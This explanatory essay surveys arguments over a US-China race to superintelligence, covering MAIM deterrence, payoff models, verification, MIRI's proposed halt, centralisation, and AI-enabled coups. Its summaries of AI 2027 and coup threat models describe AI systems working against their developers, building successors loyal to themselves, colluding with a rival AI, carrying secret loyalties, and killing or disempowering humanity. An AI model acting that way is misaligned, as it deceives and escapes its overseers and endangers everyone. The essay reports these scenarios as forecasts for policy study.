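- about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence
- about 60 per cent that China would take action, which he counts only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months
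- about 60 per cent that the United States would then back down

Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second step already includes the six-month delay, so by his own figures that chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. Neither figure includes the outcome MAIM is mainly meant to produce, in which the threat alone is enough and nobody attacks. These are one researcher's guesses, but they are noticeably more favourable to MAIM than the title of the article he had co-written in April.

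Delaney doesn't try to settle whether MAIM would be a good thing. A nuclear war might be worse than anything it prevented. But if researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long delay, then some sabotage, and some risk of escalation, could be justified. The answer also depends on how much worse one thinks a future shared with China would be than one run by the United States.

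The two answers lead to opposite policies. Someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and avoid giving them the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone who prefers an American victory should harden the data centres, spread training over many sites and commit the country to retaliating if attacked. In either case, Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment.

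### The alternative from RAND

In early 2026 Mazarr proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make itself less vulnerable by dispersing and defending its data centres and preparing its power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure to keep working through an attack.

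He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. New weapons and scientific discoveries would take years of testing and manufacturing. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest, and none when its rival would have to strike. He observes that neither government has so far behaved as though it expected such a moment. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

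Two of his RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), made a similar case that April in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without relying on either winning the race or restricting progress. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to quickly counter an adversary's new AI weapons. As with a missile submarine in the Cold War, an enemy would have little reason to attack something that would survive.

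Hendrycks and Khoja warn in response that a heavily protected and secretive race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mazarr asks for openness as well as protection, which answers part of the objection, but dispersing and concealing data centres makes it harder for China to check what they are being used for. A promise not to attack would also be much harder to keep if Mazarr were wrong that progress will be gradual. He admits that the situation could change if one side suddenly faced strategic defeat.

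Other specialists doubt the premise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, gives MAIM as an example of the hype about how military AI will affect deterrence. The argument continued into October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited Abecassis, Mazarr and the original paper for their different views of MAIM.

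## Does a race for decisive advantage defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a bid for AI dominance would be a mistake even if no rival stopped it, by sabotage or any other means. The paper came out in December 2024, a month after the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept their opponents' premises and try to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

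The argument for a race depends on two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, losing the race would be bearable. The second is that governments are fairly rational, well informed about superintelligence and concerned above all with their own survival. Otherwise, they would have no reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman do not object to the more common view in Washington, that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China. A country can do that without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

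### War, loss of control and a coup

The danger of war follows from the two premises. If Chinese leaders understood that an American superintelligence would cancel their nuclear deterrent, they would have to stop the project before it succeeded. MAIM relies on the same fear of a rival's superintelligence. A full-scale attack would invite nuclear retaliation, so Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might instead use a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres or chip factories, or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons. China would be betting that the United States also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting.

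Chinese spies might make an attack unnecessary by stealing the American research, which would let China keep up and erase the expensive U.S. lead. Security strict enough to stop them would leave China with only force, and it would probably also mean concentrating the project in a few guarded places, which would be easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop an American superintelligence project. China's leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, power supply and chip purchases would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that could only happen in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

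A rational government might still decide not to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors argue that politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might also fail, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Kennedy's government did risk nuclear war in 1962, and Rendall and his co-authors think another government might do so if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

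In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon doubts that AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, but even if he is right, the danger would remain unless leaders in Beijing and Moscow shared his doubts.

Sarah Kreps argues from the same uncertainty that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. She thinks the most dangerous time would be a long period before AGI in which nobody knew how far anyone else had got. She could be right about openness, but governments racing for a decisive weapon have strong reasons to hide what they are doing, so their race is much more likely to be fast than open.

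The risk of losing control follows from the first premise alone. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the country that built it, so losing control of it would be more harmful. The premise also makes losing control more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to outclass every other AI system in the world at the time, not only today's armies, and it could probably do that only if its capabilities had jumped very quickly. Methods of control that worked on its predecessor might then fail, with hardly any time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise raises the risk but take no position on how large the risk is, so someone who thinks it is tiny to begin with could accept their argument and still want to race.

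The first premise also implies a danger at home. If superintelligence can defeat China's armed forces, the few people who control it can probably defeat their own government. They might be the heads of a company, the leader of a national project or members of the security establishment. To prevent a coup, the AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, which aren't possible in a secret race.

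This third danger is real, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The governments in the model care about survival, and a state can survive the loss of its democracy. A president who expected to be in control might not see a danger at all. The prospect of losing democracy also gives the Chinese Communist Party, which has no democracy to lose, little reason for restraint.

### When does restraint pay?

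The three dangers affect strategy because they reduce the value of winning. People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this reasoning, which it paraphrases as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't."

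Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. The following payoffs to one country are illustrative.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 4q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which is q + 2. Holding back is better if 4q is more than q + 2, which means q is above two-thirds.

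If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2, which exceeds 4q for every possible value of q. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. The dispute depends on whether a country would do better by racing alone than by joining in restraint. As the value of racing alone rises toward 4, restraint is worthwhile only if a country is nearly certain that the other will also show restraint.

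| Value of racing alone | Chance of restraint by the other side that makes holding back worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | Over 50% |
| 3 | Over 67% |
| 3.5 | Over 80% |
| 3.9 | Over 95% |
| 5 | No chance is high enough |

A small difference in estimated risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose that dominance is worth 6 to a country that avoids war, keeps control of its AI and remains a democracy, and nothing if it fails at any of these. If the chance of failing at each is 20 per cent, the chance of succeeding at all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, and racing alone is worth about 3.1. If the chance of failing at each is 10 per cent, the chance of succeeding at all three is 73 per cent and racing alone is worth about 4.4. An official who puts each risk near 10 per cent would therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts each near 20 per cent would see a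 trust dilemma, even if they agreed about everything else.

Katzke and Futerman use values much more favorable to restraint: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. With these values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also hold back is greater than one in nine. But they chose the values to illustrate the game and did not estimate them.

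In another of their examples, however, the United States decides to build superintelligence. It believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10 per cent, which means being more than 90 per cent confident in Chinese restraint. If the risks of war and a coup raised the total danger of building to 30 per cent, it would hold back if it were more than 70 per cent confident.

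Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turned the cost of losing control into a variable. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, and a country that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Take two evenly matched countries, a contest in which the winner takes everything, and their lower setting for technological uncertainty. Their formulas then give these results:

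- If the catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, both countries race.
- If it would cost between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If it would cost more than that, each holds back even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage over the loser is only 70 per cent as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, which makes restraint easier.

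The model also has an outcome, missing from the simple table, in which only the laggard races. If one country is so far ahead that it would win nine times in ten when both behave alike, this happens for costs between about 1 and 3.7. The leader holds back whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it models the race as a single move by each of two countries that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm of a catastrophe has been rising. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that any government puts the harm above 1.6 times the value of winning.

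Researchers at RAND have also modelled the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider what countries earn from AI before AGI and when those countries expect AGI to arrive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

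### Could each side check on the other?

In a trust dilemma, each government needs good reasons to believe that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman don't expect promises to provide them, because no realistic promise can change a government's incentives when it thinks its survival is at stake. Verification doesn't change the payoffs either, but it gives each side more confidence in the other's restraint, because each would probably notice if the other started to race.

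Most arms races have no treaty to stop them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, attribute this to a tension between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal information that would help the inspectors' own side in a war. For example, someone checking that a base has no banned missiles will also find out which missiles it does have.

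Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of this problem depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. If it is deeply integrated, inspectors have to look at nearly everything. AI in general is deeply integrated, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

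Katzke and Futerman claim that satellites could detect a superintelligence project without anyone visiting the site, because it would need the largest data centres. They also point out that no economy depends on superintelligence, since it doesn't exist yet. Countries could protect their other secrets by keeping large training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips would provide more evidence.

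But satellite images can't show what a data centre is for. Companies build huge data centres to train and run commercial models, and the same buildings could be used to train a superintelligence. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting all very large training runs, but then it would restrict a major civilian industry, and the claim that the project is separate from the economy would no longer be true.

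Vaynman and Volpe, who supplied the framework, were more pessimistic when they wrote about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They put AI in an arms-control "dead zone", where its military and civilian forms are often identical and inspection would expose military and economic secrets. They thought states and companies would have to create a difference between the two forms, and proposed that the leading ones form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks. They don't directly contradict Katzke and Futerman, because they were concerned with military uses of AI, not with one enormous training project.

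A project that is visible now might be easier to hide later. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips. At Aschenbrenner's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a project that needs a million chips now would need fewer than 60,000 after two and a half years. That is close to the 50,000 or so that Amodei thought a country could buy in secret. An agreement would slow this progress by preventing some large experiments, but it would also have to cover research on algorithms or set stricter limits every year.

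### A case that doubts the prize

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* in July 2025. They say a country is racing when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first. They accept the racers' premises at first, then question two of them: that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that rivals are already racing.

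They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

- misaligned AI takes over
- a person or group uses obedient AI to seize power
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of smaller disruptions leads to collapse
- people gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what their users want

If each of these five risks had, for illustration, an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, institutions and agreements between governments, which take time to develop however capable the AI is.

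Supporters of racing often argue that slowing down gains little, because safety researchers need more capable models both to study and to use in their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. These are good reasons to doubt that technical research will make the race safe.

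They first question whether a country could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. To open such a gap, the leader would have to improve faster than rivals who can copy its methods, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal the weights. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and they doubt that a few months of quick fixes would raise it to four or five. A rival that couldn't steal the leader's work might sabotage it instead.

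An intelligence explosion might give the leading country a decisive advantage anyway, but it would also make it less likely that anyone in that country still controlled the AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a series of changes to a payoff table. The last column below shows the earlier calculation applied to their numbers.

| After considering | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Restraint alone | Trust needed for restraint |
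|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' own view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Doubts about a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then the choice is a tie |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Over one-third |

They say that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy" at the third step. That is technically correct, but racing there is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. So their arguments about catastrophes and the uncertain prize do not by themselves make restraint rational. The last step makes it rational by adding two points to the payoff for cooperation. They ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but adding those two points changes the order.

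They expect cooperation to bring joint safety research, common rules on testing, and agreements with inspections and penalties, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. They are less sure about deterrence. Threatening to disrupt rivals' projects could gain time, but better algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, and a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

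Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive also weaken part of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. If a lead won't be decisive, a rival has less reason to start a war over it, and the people who control the AI have less power to overthrow their own government. Critics of racing can argue that winning would be too dangerous or that a decisive advantage may not be attainable, but making both arguments at full strength counts some of the same risk twice. The two fit together best if leaders wrongly believe a lead would be decisive, because they could then go to war over an advantage that no one would have gained.

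### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner had already answered part of this criticism with his idea of a healthy lead, some of which the United States could use to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists other conditions the plan would need. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. It would then have to accept American safety rules, or lose a war in which the United States could bear its own losses. The U.S. government would also have to want to use its lead for safety.

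The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the reply some support, because a country with a large lead holds back in the model. But the trailing country can then have a reason to race, so the leader's restraint may not make the world much safer.

The reply also depends on how a country gets its lead. Suppose that, without a race, the United States would reach superintelligence in 48 months and China in 60. Racing shortens the American timeline to 24 months, but China copies some of the work and speeds up in response, so it gets there in 42. The American lead grows from 12 months to 18, but the time for safety work before China reaches superintelligence shrinks from 60 months to 42. If China still took 60 months, racing would give the United States a 36-month lead without reducing that time, and there would be a good case for it, but theft and imitation make this unlikely.

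Better security and chip controls can lengthen a lead without speeding up American development. The reply is therefore still a reason to protect a lead, and perhaps to slow a rival down, but it is a poor reason to speed up.

### Cheats, and rivals who see no danger

Aschenbrenner also argued that a country could break an agreement before anyone could respond. Another advocate of racing, quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, thinks compliance with a treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce" and that the winner takes all. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rational state in a trust dilemma has no reason to cheat on a partner it believes is complying, because it would face the same dangers of war, loss of control and a coup if it cheated. They even suggest that the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement.

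The case against racing rests on the premise, accepted for the sake of argument, that superintelligence brings a very rapid jump in military power. That premise also makes an agreement not to race harder to enforce, because a country could cheat quickly. Inspectors might have only a few months to discover a secret project, convince their government and stop it. If progress is gradual, inspectors have longer and a small violation matters less, but the first country to reach superintelligence also gains less. The problem of quick cheating is serious for an agreement that relies only on counting data centres, and less so for one that stops both sides well short of the dangerous point.

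Advocates of racing can also say that China may not share these premises. If Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they won't attack American data centres over it, and the danger of war largely disappears, but so does the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little sign of a race in 2025, when governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and companies were giving many models away. In October 2026, with Rendall, they still thought that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They noted that Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were in a race for survival. Advocates could answer that Chinese leaders may come to believe in superintelligence later, and that the United States should use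 the time it has. But an open American race would probably be what convinced them.

A rival that believed in decisive advantage but didn't fear losing control would be a much bigger problem. Suppose racing alone is worth 3 to the United States, which fears losing control, and 5 to China, which doesn't. China then races whatever the United States does. The United States expects this, and because it would get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, it races too. This is no longer a trust dilemma, which requires both governments to fear the same things.

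Verification can't fix this, because it would only confirm that China was racing, but penalties might. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a penalty would have to reduce China's payoff by more than 2 to bring the value of racing alone below 4. Evidence that advanced systems are hard to control could also change Chinese leaders' minds, which is a good reason to share safety research with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because each country's behaviour affects the other's. But a government that had already tried persuasion, inspections and sanctions without success would still have to decide whether to race.

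## What did AI safety researchers propose instead, and where did they disagree?

Katzke and Futerman wanted inspections that would let two wary governments hold back together. Others who worried about AI had quite different views. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, wanted the United States to win the AI race. Hendrycks wanted rival states to deter one another, Tegmark thought nobody could win, and researchers at MIRI wanted a worldwide halt. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, doubted that Western countries should combine their work into one project. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a race that can end in human extinction. They said it was a forecast, not a recommendation.

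### Did the warnings help to start a race?

In November 2024, the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One reader on the EA Forum spent the day crying and wrote "And we contributed to this" in a discussion of the news, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. The reader thought the movement had been "totally careless". Aschenbrenner had promoted his essay hard to important people, and others had laid the groundwork before him.

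Another commenter hated the recommendation but did not feel responsible for it, and asked whether anyone had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter about beating China. Someone replied that he probably would not have written it without the movement's ideas and mentors. The commenter accepted this but compared it to blaming 1930s physicists for the bomb. A harsher critic said the movement had spent its whole existence telling people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so somebody was bound to ignore the danger and try to build it first. Someone responded by asking whether the movement should have lied, and pointed out that many people in AI safety had kept quiet about AI's power and urged others to do the same.

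The record supports part of the charge. Salon (2024) had made a similar one that June, arguing that the people who warned of AI doom had popularised AGI through papers, books and conferences, and that many had gone on to work for the leading companies. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funded much of the early research on AI risk, was also an early investor in DeepMind. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the movement's writings inspired Altman to found OpenAI. It is harder to say how AI would have developed without the movement, though a contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot* sees a good argument that it would have developed in much the same way.

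There is less evidence that the warnings turned AI into a contest between states. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence already wanted to beat China in 2021, and its case did not rely on AGI. The Commerce Department did not mention AGI when it announced chip controls in 2022. Companies also had their own reasons to talk about a race. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI argued copyright rules would hurt America's chances against China. The United States already had a rivalry with China, and the safety movement probably contributed the idea that superintelligence could decide it.

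Chip controls are a more awkward case because people in the movement supported the policy itself. One commenter in the forum discussion called export controls "a declaration of hostility" that was enough to start an arms race. Another did not go that far, but had thought at the time that the controls would probably worsen a race, and disliked seeing the movement celebrate them as a great success. Neither commenter showed that the government would have acted differently without the movement's support.

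Gabriel Alfour, who started a campaign against superintelligence at the advocacy group ControlAI, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he says that most policymakers have never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction, and that policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable. He and the harsher critic could both be right, because investors and engineers heard the warnings years before most officials did, and some were more interested in the power than the danger.

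### MIRI's case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, appeared in May 2025. They belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and say that the paper gives the team's views and not those of the whole institute. They believe that superintelligence built any time soon would probably cause human extinction. They compare four scenarios and rate the risks of each:

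| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to gain dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements. They do give the national project credit for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they consider it far too risky overall. To succeed, the United States would have to do all of the following:

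1. stay ahead of China
2. keep dangerous capabilities from spreading
3. avoid a war
4. have enough chips, and methods that keep working as systems grow
5. build a superintelligence that does what its developers intend
6. turn it into a decisive strategic advantage
7. avoid a power grab at home, and be politically able to use the advantage

If the project had an independent 80 per cent chance of managing each of these, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of managing all seven. At 90 per cent each, the chance would be 48 per cent. The real chances are not independent, since a long lead would also leave more time for alignment. Some failures would also do far more harm than others. If AI stopped improving, the government would have wasted a lot of money, but if the government lost control of a superintelligence, everyone might die.

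Barnett and Scher define decisive strategic advantage much as Bostrom did, but they use the US government as their example of who might hold it. They assume that such an advantage is possible but not easy to get. They also think the United States building superintelligence first would be about as bad as China doing so, because either country's system would probably be misaligned.

Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build one without agreeing that they will ever need to use it. Barnett and Scher would then have governments use it for a halt, which might last decades.

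Several of the first steps would also serve Aschenbrenner's aims. Chip controls and better protection of model weights would help the United States keep its lead, and they would also make a halt easier to enforce. But Barnett and Scher list antagonising China as a possible side effect of chip controls. If the controls convince Beijing that America wants dominance, they could make an agreement harder to reach.

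### What a halt would forbid

Proposals for a halt did not begin as a response to the commission. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium a year earlier, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025 MIRI's team published a much more detailed draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training according to the number of calculations it takes:

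- above 10^24 calculations, nobody may train a model
- between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and monitoring
- below 10^22, they need neither

DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so under these rules nobody could have trained it. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10^15 useful calculations a second, they would need about two years to reach the upper limit, which would make cheating slow. They could reach the lower limit in about a week, so small projects could quite easily avoid the monitoring.

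The coalition would also restrict research, which the authors admit is normally a bad idea. Like Aschenbrenner, they estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single idea can also produce roughly two years of these gains at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven.

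Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used no new methods. This may be practical with so few people, but governments would still be deciding which ideas computer scientists could pursue.

The halt would have to be global. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that carried on, and could then disrupt that country's project. Such disruption resembles the sabotage in MAIM, except that it would enforce an agreed rule.

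The team acknowledges that the halt would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it. It therefore suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Should the West have one AGI project?

Two weeks after the congressional commission published its recommendation, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded that combining Western companies' AGI efforts was "probably net bad". The paper described this conclusion as very uncertain, but argued that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

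A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. But regulation could also slow competing companies down, and competition can encourage companies to expose one another's mistakes.

A centralised project could either lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Combining the West's computing power might speed up its work, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause later. But a large project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might centralise its own work in response or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

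Centralising AI development in one project could help or harm security. Spies would have fewer organisations to break into, and the government could give the project its best protection. But the project would be a more valuable target, so China would probably try harder to break in and start earlier. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to keep AI from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

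Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. If there were several projects, experts at each could recognise wrongdoing at the others, and each would have to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its most capable AI to itself and would have closer ties to the government. To limit this power, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or restrict the project's right to lobby and buy media companies. But Forethought had seen no plan explaining what would make the project obey such rules once it was very powerful. Aschenbrenner's reliance on courts and the chain of command has the same weakness.

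### How could a few people seize power?

In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, set out this danger in more detail. They thought that the likeliest plotters were heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They were concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning and hacking, and they identified three ways it could help:

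- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei had feared dictators would.
- Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and other people could then put it to work in the government or the army.
- A few senior people could have the only access to the most capable AI, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

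The proposed remedies include rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several groups to the best systems. Governments would also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be difficult if they had merged all the suppliers into one.

A coup and a loss of control may be harder to separate than this suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI with power and could hardly use other people to watch it, so a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. But if the plotters kept control, that would be evidence that the AI was following orders.

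### The race in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years, with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China has fewer chips, so it concentrates them in one place and steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. That autumn, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against them. The news leaks, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep going when China is only months behind.

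In one ending, the committee continues. The AI designs a successor loyal to it rather than to people, the American and Chinese systems reach a deal that the two governments mistake for peace, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down, returns to AI whose reasoning people can read, and brings in outside alignment researchers. The United States gets a superintelligence that people can control. That AI makes a deal with China's misaligned one, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

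The second ending is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, because the United States uses part of its lead to work on safety and still wins. But it works only if the lead is long enough and researchers can solve alignment in months. It also produces the concentration of power that Forethought fears. MIRI's researchers want a verified agreement before the dangerous systems exist, and neither ending includes one.

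*AI 2027* says it aims to predict accurately and does not recommend either ending. It calls its slowdown ending optimistic about alignment, does not endorse many of the choices in it, and invites others to write better scenarios. *Against racing to AGI* also says that *AI 2027* predicts a race but does not endorse one. People can still act on a forecast in ways its authors would not like. A government might conclude from the race ending that it should slow down, or from the theft of the model that it should tighten security and go faster.

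In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critic complains that putting a year in the title would hurt credibility when 2027 came. One of the authors replies that they would probably have changed it if the critic had objected in time, and that for a while he had preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

### What racers, halters and sceptics assume

Amadori and colleagues sorted expert opinion in September 2025 into three "doctrines", which make it easier to see where the disagreement lies.

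| | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | Superintelligence may come within years | Much the same | More slowly |
| Who controls it | Whoever builds it | Nobody | People, though AI does much of their work |
| Who gains power | The first to build it | The AI | Perhaps those who own AI, within the existing economy |
| Main danger | A rival builds it first | Anyone builds it | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation |

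People who would race to develop AI and people who would halt its development mostly agree about how fast AI is improving. Rapid progress is therefore evidence against the replacement doctrine, but it gives little reason to choose between racing and halting. That choice depends mainly on whether people can keep control of superintelligence.

Amadori and colleagues are not neutral between the doctrines, since one of them is Alfour, the ControlAI campaigner. They acknowledge that many experts hedge. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to lead, but Scher and colleagues report that he puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. Forethought's researchers don't fit neatly into one doctrine either. They take seriously the idea that whoever controls very advanced AI could dominate, but they worry that the winner might be a small group at home. Amadori and colleagues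 mention this possibility briefly, noting that a state that won the race might not stay stable.

### How hard is alignment?

Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that a lead of a year or two would allow useful safety work, while MIRI's team thinks that even a five-year pause might be too short. Automating alignment research could shorten the time needed. If AI systems worked ten times as fast as people, they would do twenty years of research in two. Aschenbrenner's old team at OpenAI aimed to automate the research, and Anthropic has worked on the same idea. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may not be good enough to solve the problem, that anything more capable would be more dangerous to build, and that people would need some reason to trust the answers.

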